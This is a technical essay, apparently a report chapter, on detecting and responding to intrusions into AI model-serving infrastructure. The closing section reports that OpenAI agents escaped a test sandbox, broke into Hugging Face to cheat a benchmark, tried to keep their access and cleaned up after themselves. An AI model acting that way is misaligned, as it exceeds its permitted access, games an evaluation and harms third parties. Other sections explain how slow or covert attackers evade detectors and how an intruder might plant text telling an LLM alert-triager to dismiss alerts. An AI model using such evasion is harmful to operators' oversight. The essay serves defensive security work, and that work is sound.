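The figure of 173 days is too pessimistic for an operator who can accept one false declaration every 10,000 hours. The threshold ln 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 hours between false declarations, but when each observation adds so little to W, the true average is millions of hours. The operator can simulate a safe server and lower the threshold until false declarations come every 10,000 hours on average. The delay is then about six weeks for a CUSUM tuned to 3% and about 14 weeks for one tuned to 20%. Since 10,000 hours is about 60 weeks, a declaration from the CUSUM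 tuned to 20% multiplies the odds of this kind of compromise by only about four.

A *worst-case design* starts from the quietest intruder that the operator wants to catch. If the operator tunes the CUSUM to an alert rate of 3%, W rises on average for every alert rate above about 2.5%. However, the CUSUM then responds more slowly to noisy intruders. At the guaranteed threshold, it takes about 126 hours to detect an alert rate of 20%, instead of 31. Running both versions side by side, each with a threshold of ln 20,000, reduces that delay to 33 hours but lengthens the first-order delay for the quiet intruder to 186 days.

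The intruder can respond by going below the minimum the operator chose. At an alert rate of 2.2%, the first-order delay is more than ten years, regardless of tuning.

### A separate model for each stage

PARD-SSM, the system by Hiremath and colleagues, is a *switching state-space model*. It has four stages (normal traffic, reconnaissance, movement between machines, and copying data out), and each stage has its own rule for how traffic develops over time. Every second, the software reduces the traffic to 17 measurements, such as the number of destination addresses and the ratio of incoming to outgoing bytes. Within stage s, the hidden traffic conditions x follow

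x(t) = Aₛ × x(t − 1) + noise

In the normal stage, the matrix Aₛ makes modelled traffic return to its average after a burst, while in the copying stage it lets outgoing volume keep growing. The assumption of growth fits an attacker who copies quickly better than one who sends out a small, constant amount.

To keep up with change, the software re-estimates its parameters at every step, giving the new data a weight of 1% and the old estimate 99%. An old estimate's weight falls by half after 69 steps, which is little more than a minute at one step per second. An estimate that adapts this quickly can follow a surge in demand, but it can also shift until an intruder's behaviour looks normal.

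Another problem is that the printed update for each stage's noise multiplies the new data by the stage's probability, then divides by almost the same number. The noise estimate for a stage with a probability of 1% therefore adapts to current traffic nearly as fast as the estimate for a stage with 99%. During a long safe period, the estimates for the attack stages would come to reflect ordinary traffic.

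PARD-SSM limits false alarms by raising an alert only when the probabilities it assigns to the stages differ enough from those it predicted one step earlier, as measured by the KL divergence. This rule can miss an attack that becomes apparent gradually, even when the model ends up assigning it a high probability. In an example with two stages, where the prediction equals the previous probabilities, the divergence is about 4.5 if the probability of an attack jumps from 1% to 99% in one step. If it climbs over the same range by one percentage point per step, the divergence never exceeds 0.004.

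In the published tests, the re-estimation made little difference. PARD-SSM scored 98.2% with it and 96.1% without it on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real. Hiremath and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate only as "Low", so an operator can't work out how many alerts would be genuine on its own network. They acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could shape traffic to evade the system, and leave worst-case methods to future work.

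### Re-learning what is normal

An operator can also deal with drift by regularly updating the distribution for safe servers, so that lasting changes in the service don't keep looking like intrusions. However, a patient attacker can then gradually shift this baseline, which is known as *baseline poisoning*.

Suppose a detector flags any week in which egress is more than 10% above the week before. Growth of 9% a week never triggers it, yet traffic reaches ten times the original level after 27 weeks. A successful product can also grow this fast, so the total alone doesn't show whether there is an intruder. An intruder who is already present when the baseline is first measured doesn't need to build up traffic gradually. PARD-SSM, for example, scales its measurements to a one-hour calibration period, so any activity in that hour counts as normal.

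A fixed reference exposes slow cumulative change, as when an operator compares a model with the originally approved version. The reference will still need occasional updates, but the operator should make one only after finding a cause for the change. Outgoing bytes per request are more useful here than total bytes, because new customers raise the total but shouldn't make each answer longer.

Freshly rebuilt servers can also serve as a baseline. Suppose they raise alerts in 2% of hours, while servers that have run the same release for a month under the same load raise them in 3%. Neither the release nor the load explains the difference. With 100 servers in each group, about two days of data give a 90% chance of detecting it at a 5% false-alarm rate. This assumes the intruder is on all the older servers. If only one is compromised, the difference between the groups is far too small to detect.

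An attacker who can change the records can manipulate a model's inferences more directly. Caballero, Camacho and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data*, tested this on a hidden Markov model with three states, six kinds of observation and five time steps. The attacker saw the true observations but knew the model's probabilities only approximately. By altering one of the five observations, the attacker could cut the estimated probability of the second state at the third step from about 95% to 10%, or raise that of the first state from almost zero to 80%.

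This small change had such an effect because observation type 1 is far more likely in the model's first state (69.9%) than in its second (0.1%). Replacing the third observation with type 1 therefore favours the first state by 699 to 1, which outweighs the other four observations.

Operators can guard against this by never treating an observation as nearly impossible. Suppose the model allows a 10% chance that the third record is a random replacement. A successful change then lowers the belief in the second state to about 41%, compared with about 4% in the original model. The true record still gives a belief of 94%.

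Caballero and colleagues found that attacks on so few observations were usually ineffective. Altering many observations blindly did better in the median case, but the results varied widely. Their attacker could also see the whole record before choosing what to change, whereas an intruder trying to fool a live filter doesn't know what observations will come next. The researchers tested a general model and a program that labels parts of speech, not an intrusion detector.

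### Revising several models at once

An operator can maintain several models and update the probability of each, instead of repeatedly adjusting a single model. *Conjectural online learning*, the method in the 2024 paper by Hammar and colleagues, works this way. The operator starts with a set of conjectures about how the system or the attacker behaves. After each observation, it updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule, picks a conjecture at random according to those probabilities, and simulates a few steps ahead to choose an action.

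Hammar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the probabilities concentrate on the conjectures with the smallest KL divergence from the true model, even if the true model isn't in the set. For conjectures about the system, the proof requires the true model to stay fixed. In a simulation with two conjectures about the number of clients, the defender settled on the right one after 18 time steps. When the number of clients changed at every step, the probabilities never settled.

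They also compared the method with Snort, the intrusion detection program mentioned earlier, on an emulated network of 64 servers. Halfway through the description of the test, at step 50, the pattern of alerts changes:

| Source of the traffic | No alert | Medium-priority alert | High-priority alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients, before step 50 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Attacker, before step 50 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
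| Clients, from step 50 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Attacker, from step 50 | 10% | 10% | 80% |

From step 50, innocent clients produce exactly the pattern that the attacker produced before. A fixed model would soon classify them all as attackers, because ten observations from one client would typically multiply the odds of an attack by nearly 300. Despite this change, conjectural learning was one of the two methods that blocked the least client traffic and one of the two that blocked the most attack traffic. Each of the two Snort settings did well on only one of these measures.

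This is good evidence that the method can handle drift between known alternatives, but much weaker evidence that it can handle adaptive attackers. The defender had both versions of the table among its conjectures from the start, and the attacker attacked at every step without reacting to the defence. If learning takes 18 steps, an attacker who changes behaviour more often than every 18 steps could keep the defender permanently out of date. A larger set of conjectures covers more possibilities but slows learning. In the simulations, convergence took 13 minutes with two conjectures about the system, and more than three hours with 192 conjectures about the system and four about how far ahead the attacker plans.

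The method in the 2025 paper by Hammar and colleagues adapts to changes within seconds, but it treats the attacker's strategy as fixed and needs an updated model when that strategy changes. The operator would still have to notice the change first.

### Random checks and the FlipIt game

All these methods need the intruder to leave some trace in the telemetry, but some other measures do not. Rebuilding a server removes an intruder regardless of the alert rate, and comparing the weights with a signed digest detects an alteration even if it left no trace in the telemetry. The attacker's best defence against such measures is to know when they will happen.

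Suppose the operator rebuilds each server every 14 days on average, and a thief needs ten days on one server to copy the weights.

| Timing of the rebuilds | Chance that the copy finishes first |
|---|---|
| Every 14 days, and the thief doesn't know the dates | 29% |
| Every 14 days, and the thief starts just after a rebuild | 100% |
| Random, equally likely at every moment | 49% |

The regular schedule is better only while it stays secret, because a thief who sees one rebuild can predict all the later ones. If the timing is fully random, the thief can't use the date of the last rebuild to predict the next. The program that draws the random times has to run somewhere the thief can't reach. A rebuild also must not bring back the same weakness or leave a stolen key valid.

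*FlipIt* models the contest between attacker and defender as a game. According to *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015), it was created in response to an attack on the security company RSA. As *BG-FlipIn* (2025) describes the game, a defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a server. Either can take control at any time by making a move, but finds out who is in control only by moving. Each player tries to hold the resource for as long as possible, and in the original game each move also reduces the player's score.

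In the basic version, both players move at regular intervals but choose the time of their first move at random. Let the defender move every d days and the attacker every a days, with a at least as long as d. Each of the attacker's moves gains d/2 days of control on average before the defender takes the server back. If a move costs the attacker as much as k days of control are worth, the average gain per day is

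(d/2 − k) / a

This is negative whenever d is less than 2k, even if the attacker moves more often than the defender. For example, if breaking in costs as much as 20 days of control are worth, rebuilding more often than every 40 days makes the attack unprofitable. The operator doesn't need to detect anything to achieve this, but must guess k.

FlipIt rewards each player for time in control. This suits the case where an intruder uses a hijacked server to mine cryptocurrency or run the model, because the intruder's benefit grows with time. It fits weight theft poorly, because a thief who has finished copying the weights keeps them even after losing the server.

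Later versions relax other assumptions. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes an extension called FlipThem, in which the attacker needs either all of several resources or any one of them. When every replica holds the full weights, the attacker needs only one, so each additional replica gives another chance to steal them. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* models an attacker who sees the defender's moves, which is realistic for rebuilds because an intruder notices losing access. Strategies that adapt to the opponent are harder to analyse. *QFlip* (2019) reports that the original work on FlipIt found an adaptive strategy that does best against some simple opponents but not against all, and left the design of general adaptive strategies open.

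### What slowness costs the attacker

Ramtin (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studies an attacker who knows γ, the required average time between false alarms, and sets the pace of the attack based on it. The detection delay grows with ln γ when the attacker's pace is fixed, but Ramtin derives conditions under which a covert attacker can make it grow in proportion to γ itself. Under those conditions, making false alarms ten times rarer also makes the detection delay about ten times longer.

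Such an attacker also achieves less per hour. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) finds that the total damage is greatest when the shift in the measurements is proportional to 1/√γ. Suppose a server's hourly egress normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 GB, and damage means the extra data sent out before the operator declares a compromise. The standard formulas for a CUSUM tuned to the thief's actual pace, with γ at 10,000 hours, give these averages:

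| Extra data per hour | Delay | Total taken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 5,600 hours | 56 GB |
| 34 MB | 2,250 hours | 77 GB |
| 100 MB | 610 hours | 61 GB |
| 500 MB | 49 hours | 25 GB |

The thief can't expect more than about 77 GB at any pace, which is less than a tenth of a one-terabyte model. Making false declarations a hundred times rarer raises this maximum only tenfold. But if the thief controls 1,000 servers whose traffic varies independently, the normal variation in their combined egress is about 32 times as large as for one server, which raises the maximum by the same factor, to about 2.4 TB.

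The same trade-off appears in the *square-root law* of covert communication, which Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved for radio signals in random noise in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. A sender uses a noisy channel n times while a warden listens through noise of their own. The sender wants the warden's false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities to add up to nearly 1, the sum that blind guessing gives. The sender can then transmit only on the order of √n bits. If the sender tries to transmit more, then as n grows, either the warden becomes certain to detect the signal or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

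The alert example shows why a square root appears. If an intruder raises the alert rate from 2% to 2% + x, and x is small, the KL divergence per hour is roughly

D ≈ x² / (2 × 0.02 × 0.98)

Over n hours, the evidence adds up to n × D. To keep this total below a fixed amount, the intruder must shrink x in proportion to 1/√n, so the total extra activity, n × x, grows only in proportion to √n. Doing twice as much at the same risk takes four times as long. By contrast, seeded replay limits the data hidden in each token of an answer, so the total limit grows in direct proportion to traffic.

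The square-root law depends on the warden knowing what the noise looks like. Bash and colleagues require a known lower bound on the warden's noise for a sender to reach the full √n, and an operator can hold a thief to that limit only if it knows its normal traffic very well. Suppose it knows only that normal egress is 1,000 GB a day, give or take 1%. A thief who takes 10 GB a day stays within that uncertainty however long the operator watches, and has a terabyte after 100 days. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) cites radio research in which a jammer helps a sender achieve a positive rate, meaning one that doesn't shrink over time. Innocent drift in a serving stack could help a thief in the same way.

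### Scores on fixed datasets

Most published scores come from recordings made before the detector existed, so the attackers in them could not react to it. Hiremath and colleagues used two such datasets, from 2015 and 2017. The 2017 one covers five days of traffic and 15 attack scenarios. In the model they trained on it, normal traffic has an 8% chance of turning into an attack stage at each step. At one step per second, a safe period would last about 12 seconds on average. Because the recording contains so many attacks, an operator who reused these probabilities would start with a base rate that is far too high.

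Artificial data can make the problem even easier. In the dataset by Tijjani and colleagues, the data-theft stage has only one type of alert, for connections through the anonymity network Tor, and the stage before it has only one, for scanning. A model can identify either stage from a single alert, which helps explain the near-perfect scores. An attacker who sent the data out by any other route would produce no alert for that stage, but the test doesn't include this case.

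A high score on recorded attacks shows that a detector recognises those attacks, but not how much the score would fall once the attacker adapts. A detector that fails on the recording is unlikely to do better against someone who is trying to avoid it. To measure the effect of adaptation, researchers would have to let a test team study the detector and change tactics over repeated attempts, while the detector runs on months of ordinary traffic at a stated false-alarm rate. The useful result would be how much data or control the team obtained before detection, since a slow attacker can lower the detection rate without achieving much.

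## Choosing which alerts to investigate and when to act

Even well-tuned detectors usually raise more alerts than an operator's staff can examine. Kim and Dán's *Dynamic Alert Prioritization for Real-time Situational Awareness* cites estimates that one investigation takes between a few minutes and 30 minutes. The fleet of 10,000 servers in the base-rate example produces about a hundred false alerts and one true alert a day. At 20 minutes each, investigating them all would take about 34 hours, or more than four eight-hour shifts.

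An analyst's verdict on an alert is also evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose an analyst misjudges 10% of real alerts and 10% of false ones. A verdict of "real" is then nine times as probable for a real alert as for a false one. In the base-rate example, that verdict raises the probability of compromise after one alert from 0.9% to 7.5%, and a verdict of "false" lowers it to 0.1%. If both error rates were 1%, a verdict of "real" would raise the probability from 0.9% to 47%.

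### Picking the most informative alerts

The simplest way to choose alerts is to rank them by a fixed criterion such as severity. Kim and Dán argue that this ignores what analysts have already learned. If three investigations have traced one kind of alert to a faulty release, a fourth will probably add little. They use a hidden Markov model to choose the alerts whose investigation should reduce uncertainty in the belief about the hidden state. In simulations, this cut the belief's mean squared error by up to 50% compared with simpler policies.

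A more accurate belief doesn't always lead to earlier detection. Kim, Dán and Zhu aim for earlier detection in *Human-in-the-loop Cyber Intrusion Detection Using Active Learning*. Their method repeats the following steps.

1. The software computes how probable all the alerts so far would be if the system were safe, and how probable under several versions of an attack.
2. It picks a limited number of alerts, old or new, for analysts to examine.
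3. The analysts label each one real or false, and may be wrong.
4. The software adjusts the probabilities for those alerts and recalculates.
5. It declares an attack when the likelihood ratio of the best attack hypothesis to "safe" passes a threshold.

They propose two policies for the second step. *Max Ratio* picks the alerts whose verdicts are expected to change the likelihood ratio most. *Max KL* picks those whose verdicts are expected to most change the KL divergence between the alert distributions under attack and under normal operation. It uses the divergence because doubling it roughly halves the detection delay, as in the CUSUM calculations.

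One alert type in the simulation appears in 53% of safe time steps and 98% of steps in the first attack stage, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If an analyst who never errs labels the alert real, the software halves the alert's assumed false-alarm probability, which raises the ratio to 3.8. If the analyst labels it false, the ratio falls to 1, so the alert no longer counts as evidence. This rule gives too little weight to a perfect analyst's "real" verdict, which should confirm an attack because only an attacker can cause a real alert. Analysts may re-examine an alert, and each further "real" verdict doubles the ratio again. That is reasonable if the checks are independent, but an analyst who was wrong the first time may well repeat the mistake.

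The goal is to minimize the average detection delay while keeping a required average time between false declarations. Kim and colleagues simulated a three-stage attack consisting of a probe, a break-in and a flood of traffic. Their static baseline always examines the alert types with the lowest false-alarm rates. They also simulated a stealthier attacker with a tenth of the usual chance of triggering the most informative alert. The table shows how much sooner Max KL detected the attack than the baseline did when analysts could examine one alert per step.

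| Share of alerts the analyst misjudges | Ordinary attacker | Stealthy attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 65% |
| 10% | 72% | 64% |
| 20% | 60% | 59% |
| 30% | 35% | 49% |
| 40% | 16% | 26% |

The headline figure of 79% therefore applies only if analysts never make mistakes, and the average for the ordinary attacker is 52%. The gain against the stealthy attacker is perhaps more useful, because that attacker took nearly ten times as long to detect. With one investigation per step, the new policies also did at least as well as the baseline with four. A policy from Kim and Dán's earlier work, which investigates the most ambiguous alerts, did almost as well against the ordinary attacker but poorly against the stealthy one.

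The limit on false declarations is weaker than it looks. Each simulated run lasted 20,000 steps of 20 minutes, and the researchers set the thresholds so that false declarations came 18,000 steps apart on average, or 250 days. But a run can't record a gap longer than 20,000 steps, so an average of 18,000 would also result if a tenth of the runs had a false declaration almost immediately and the rest had none. The paper's other figures suggest this pattern. For the ordinary attacker, when analysts made mistakes, the two policies had already made a false declaration in 3% to 21% of the cases with no attack in the first 20 steps. An operator who wants one false declaration in 250 days should test the method on much longer runs.

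Kim and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the attack's stages in advance, and they leave attackers who try to mislead the selection policy to future work.

### Language models as investigators

Kim and colleagues note that their model can also describe a program that investigates alerts and has its own error rate. A language model that reads the logs around an alert and gives a verdict would be one such program. It could examine many more alerts than a person, though perhaps less accurately.

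Their simulations suggest that accepting less accuracy for more speed can be worthwhile. Adding a second investigator who misjudged 30% of alerts but examined four per step reduced the detection delay about as much as adding one who misjudged 10% and examined one per step. The benefit depended on the policy for selecting alerts, and under the static baseline, adding an error-prone investigator could lengthen the delay.

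In the base-rate example, suppose a language model dismisses 95% of false alerts and 10% of real ones. Analysts then receive about six alerts a day instead of a hundred, which is two hours of work instead of 34. The probability that a forwarded alert is real rises from 0.9% to about 14%. But the operator misses a tenth of the real alerts its detectors raise.

An operator needs both the false-positive and false-negative rates to judge this trade-off. Overall accuracy is nearly useless, since a model that dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time. Asking the same model several times may not help much, because its mistakes are likely to recur.

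The intruder can also write some of what the model reads. Command lines, file names and request text may contain instructions to dismiss the alert, or an innocent explanation like the one in Symantec's sample. The operator should therefore measure the model's error rates on attacks designed to fool it, and have people check a random sample of dismissed alerts.

Choosing a response is harder than sorting alerts. In their 2025 paper on belief aggregation, Hammar and colleagues compare automated methods for defending CAGE-2, a simulated network. None of the three published language-model methods they list matched the best results, though newer models may do better.

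### Acting on a small probability

Suppose that rebuilding a server costs 1 unit and leaving a compromised one running costs 50. If p is the probability of compromise, leaving the server alone costs 50 × p on average. Rebuilding is cheaper when

50 × p > 1

which means whenever p is above 2%. In the four-hour example from the section on hidden Markov models, the operator would rebuild in the third hour, when the belief reached 9.1%, although the server was still ten times as likely to be safe as compromised. At a belief of exactly 2%, 49 out of 50 rebuilds are unnecessary, and the fiftieth pays for them all.

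This rule treats the decision as if the operator had only one chance to make it. In reality the operator can wait for another observation or ask an analyst. Suppose an investigation takes an hour, costs 0.1 units and gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. If the server is compromised, 2 of the 50 units of loss occur during that hour. At a belief of 5%, rebuilding immediately costs 1 and doing nothing costs 2.5. Investigating first, and rebuilding only if the verdict is "real", costs about 0.58:

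- 0.10 for the analyst's time
- 0.10 for the expected loss while waiting (5% × 2)
- 0.14 for rebuilding after a "real" verdict, which has a probability of 14%
- 0.24 for compromises that the analyst wrongly dismisses (5% × 10% × 48)

Repeating the calculation for other probabilities of compromise gives three ranges. The operator should leave the server alone below about 0.5%, investigate between 0.5% and 10.5%, and rebuild at once above 10.5%. If the intruder works faster and 20 of the 50 units are lost in the first hour, the range for investigating narrows to between 0.8% and 3.4%. An operator who fears a quick theft of the weights should therefore rebuild on much weaker evidence than one who fears a slow theft.

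Decisions also repeat. A rebuilt server can be compromised again an hour later, and an intruder who stays costs the operator something every hour. The usual framework for such problems is the *partially observed Markov decision process* (POMDP). It adds actions and costs to a hidden Markov model, so each action can affect the next state, the next observation or both. The lowest achievable long-run cost J from a belief b satisfies

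J(b) = min over u of [g(b, u) + α × Σ P(z | b, u) × J(b′)]

Here u is an action, g is its expected immediate cost, and z is the observation that follows. The belief filter turns b, u and z into the next belief b′. The factor α, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. An investigation is an action that takes time and produces a better observation. The equation is exact but can rarely be solved, because the operator would need J for every possible belief, so researchers look for shortcuts.

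### When a threshold is enough

Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, studied a defender who has a fixed list of defensive actions and must decide when to take each one. For a single action, Hammar proved that the best policy is to act as soon as the defender's belief that an intrusion is happening reaches some threshold. With several actions, each has its own threshold, and later actions require at least as strong a belief as earlier ones.

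The result for several actions requires that a larger observation is always stronger evidence of an intrusion. If the only states are safe and compromised, the operator can meet this requirement by ranking observations by their likelihood ratio instead of by the number of alerts. A suspicious silence in the logs can then rank above an ordinary alert.

To test the policy, Hammar built a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of an IT network with real software, simulated customers and scripted attackers. The defender could recover compromised user accounts, then block addresses that the intrusion detector had flagged, and finally block all incoming traffic. A program estimated the alert distributions from 21,000 measurements, each covering 30 seconds, and learned the thresholds over 10,000 simulated attacks.

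On the digital twin, the learned policies performed almost as well as an ideal defender who knew when the intrusion began. They stopped nearly every intrusion and rarely used up their actions before one started, although this early use was more common against the two more skilled attackers. They also performed much better than a policy of acting on every alert or one of letting the Snort intrusion detector drop traffic by its own rules.

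These attackers followed fixed scripts, and the defender chose only when to take each action, not which one to take. In the mathematical model, only the final action ends an intrusion, but in an AI service, reloading the weights or rebuilding a server can end part of a compromise earlier. The theorem therefore supports the idea of rising thresholds for an AI service but doesn't give their values.

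### Deciding when to rebuild replicas

A service with many replicas is closer to how AI models are served. Hammar and colleagues put eight replicas behind a public gateway. At each step, the defender chose which replicas to restart from a clean image and was penalized for each compromised replica left running and each unnecessary restart.

Eight replicas have 256 combinations of safe and compromised states. To make the problem manageable, the researchers replaced the infinitely many possible beliefs about these combinations with 32,896 representative ones and computed a policy for those in 17 minutes. Each representative belief either treats one combination as certain or gives two combinations 50% each, which is too coarse to distinguish a belief of 1% from one of 10%. That difference matters when the threshold is 2%.

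*Rollout* makes up for this during operation. Before each decision, the software simulates the outcomes of different actions over the next steps and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. The comparison included PPO, a common method that learns by trial and error. In a second test, the researchers started background programs after 200 steps, which changed the normal pattern of alerts.

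| Method | Cost with stable alerts | Cost when the alert pattern changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 20.1 | 20.9 |
| PPO | 19.7 | 49.7 |
| Precomputed policy without rollout | 106.0 | 114.5 |
| Restart every fifth step | 168.1 | 168.1 |

PPO performed as well as rollout on average while nothing changed, but its results varied far more between runs. Rollout took about 19 seconds per decision, which fits within the test's 30-second steps.

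The poor result for regular restarts may not carry over to an AI service. In the researchers' worked example, a safe replica has at least a 20% chance of becoming compromised at each step. If the testbed used the same rate, a replica stayed safe for two and a half minutes on average, so restarting every fifth step left replicas compromised for long periods. The costs also leave out the time a restart takes. A replica that has to load and check a terabyte of weights could be unavailable for much longer than the small test machines.

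### Evidence from an industrial plant

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) show what the one-shot rule can miss. They emulated a plant in which three computers supervise two water tanks. An attacker discovers a computer, scans it, breaks in, learns how it controls the tanks and tampers with a tank. The defender sees only packet counts and can reset a computer, a tank or everything.

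At each step, the defender incurs a penalty of 1.5 for a computer the attacker has broken into, 3.5 once the attacker has learned to control the tanks from it, and 10 for a corrupted tank. Resetting a computer incurs a penalty of 2. The simple policy used for comparison resets a component when its expected penalty for the current step exceeds a threshold based on the reset penalty. If that threshold is 2, the defender never resets a computer that the attacker has only broken into, even when certain of the break-in, because the penalty for one step is 1.5. However, the break-in penalty reaches 3 after two steps, which is more than the penalty for a reset.

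A learned policy that used a particle filter to estimate the hidden state outperformed this rule in simulation against all three attackers tested. It did nearly as well as a defender who could see everything. Versions that used only the latest packet counts, or only the latest four sets of counts, did worse, which suggests that summarising the whole history as a belief is worth the effort. The learned policy did somewhat worse on the emulated plant than in simulation, as Le and Stadler expected.

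The researchers collected 40,000 measurements over 14 days, but estimating the packet counts separately for every combination of state and defensive action would have taken about 100 million measurements, or roughly a century at the same pace. They therefore assumed that the counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at that moment. Under this assumption, the counts look exactly the same when an intruder has taken over a computer and is waiting as when there is no intruder.

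### Graded actions for a model service

An operator of a deployed model has several responses between doing nothing and shutting down. Each needs its own probability threshold, which is the cost of the action divided by the loss it would prevent. The operator compares that threshold with the probability of the specific compromise the action addresses, since replacing keys helps if someone has stolen one but does nothing about altered weights. The costs in this table are invented to show the calculation.

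| Action | Compromise it addresses | What can survive it | Cost | Loss prevented | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate credentials | Abuse of a working key | An intruder on a server who can read the new key | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Lower the egress cap | Copying of the weights | A slow theft, and pieces already taken | 5 | 250 | 2% |
| Withdraw and rebuild a replica | Break-in on a serving machine | The flaw that let the intruder in | 1 | 50 | 2% |
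| Reload signed weights | Altered weights | An intruder who can alter them again | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Stop serving | A compromise across the fleet | A copy of the weights already outside | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |

The thresholds assume that the operator takes one action at a time. If lowering the egress cap has already slowed a theft, stopping the service prevents less additional loss, so the operator needs a stronger belief that a theft is happening to justify it.

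Withdrawing a replica from traffic and rebuilding it work better as two separate steps. An isolated replica can't harm customers, and the operator can save its memory and logs before rebuilding it. If the alert proves false, the replica can return to service within minutes.

Removing an intruder's access one piece at a time can also warn them. An intruder who loses one key may switch to another or finish copying the weights more quickly. An operator who suspects several footholds may do better to cap outbound traffic first, then find as many footholds as it can and remove them together.

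Automatic responses need limits because an intruder who knows the thresholds could trigger false alerts to disrupt the service. A faulty release could also push the estimated probability of compromise above 2% on every replica at once. The operator could let software withdraw up to 5% of replicas automatically and require a person's approval to withdraw more. That person has to be reachable and have the authority to decide, as the failed escalation during the Hugging Face intrusion illustrates.

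### When a belief becomes a duty to report

Developers of the most capable models may also have to report a compromise to an authority. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to, modification of, or theft of the weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report a theft with no known victims under that provision.

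The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required less certainty. Developers had to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Theft of the weights counted as an incident if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The legislature has since amended the act, so the wording in force may differ.

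Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights. The first report is due within five days of when a company learns, or thinks it reasonably likely, that its model was involved.

None of these texts gives a probability. A 9% belief that a server is compromised can justify rebuilding it, but few people would call that a discovery or a reasonable belief. The operator should keep a dated record of its belief and the evidence behind it, since later observations can make an early compromise look much more obvious than it was at the time, as smoothing did in the four-hour example.

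## How the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was detected

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. The agents escaped from the test environment and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions. Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never meant to release, and some to GPT-5.6 Sol.

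The agents broke into machines and held working keys, which are two of the four states of compromise. They entered through machines that process datasets, not machines that serve a model, and neither company reports that the agents stole or altered any weights. The case therefore provides evidence about detecting an intruder in the surrounding infrastructure, but little evidence about tests of the weights or of a model's answers.

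### Four and a half days of activity

Hugging Face published the main technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July 2026. According to the summary Schneier quotes, it covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The daily counts below come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a digest of that account by the IT company noze.

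| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from OpenAI's test environment, setting up a command channel |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spread through Hugging Face's server clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

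The agents spent about two and a half days of this time inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. The company's internal sensors could have recorded little of the activity in the first two days, which accounts for 28% of the actions.

On 11 July the agents published a malicious dataset that made a processing machine disclose its files, including credentials. They later used a second flaw to run commands. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 processing machines and went from controlling one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

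The figure of 17,600 is a count of the agents' actions, and it doesn't show how many of them Hugging Face's monitoring had recorded at the time. The agents had taken over an outside machine as their base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face's team retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine, then matched them to its own.

Another team found evidence that didn't depend on either company's logs. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public repositories where the agents had stored tools, command output and stolen files. The team retrieved 510 of the 544 objects in them. All the uploads were made in under nine hours on 11 and 12 July, so they show how the agents gained administrator access but little else.

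### Alerts that did not reach anyone in time

In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face credits the detection to language models that sort security telemetry and to "the correlation of those signals". The company also says that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes, on any day of the week. This suggests that a serious alert could previously wait for a response, and the agents did most of their work inside the clusters on a Saturday and a Sunday.

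noze's digest is less favourable. It reports that several layers of monitoring produced signals during the attack, but that Hugging Face's systems did not raise the severity of the alerts as they should have. As a result, nobody assembled the signals into a single picture while the attack was running.

The two accounts conflict only if they describe the same moment. The software may have linked the signals by Monday, when the security team cut the agents' network access, but too late or at too low a severity to bring anyone in on Saturday. This reading fits the change to the paging system and is probably right, but it remains an inference because neither account gives the time of the first alert or of the correlation. The difference matters to other operators because one whose software never combines its alerts needs a better statistical model, while one whose software combines them without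 notifying anyone needs different severity rules and someone on call.

Many of the individual signals would have looked harmless. The agents sent commands and results through public services such as file-sharing sites, and through datasets on Hugging Face itself. Machines that process those datasets contact the platform all the time, so the destination of their traffic has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The timing of the traffic may have been more informative. OpenAI reports that a script on the compromised machines checked for new commands every five seconds, or 17,280 requests a day from each machine at exact intervals.

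Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But it tried a great many routes, most of which failed. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that defenders now face thousands of minor events that make sense only in combination. Intelliway sells a product to address this problem, but its description fits the other accounts.

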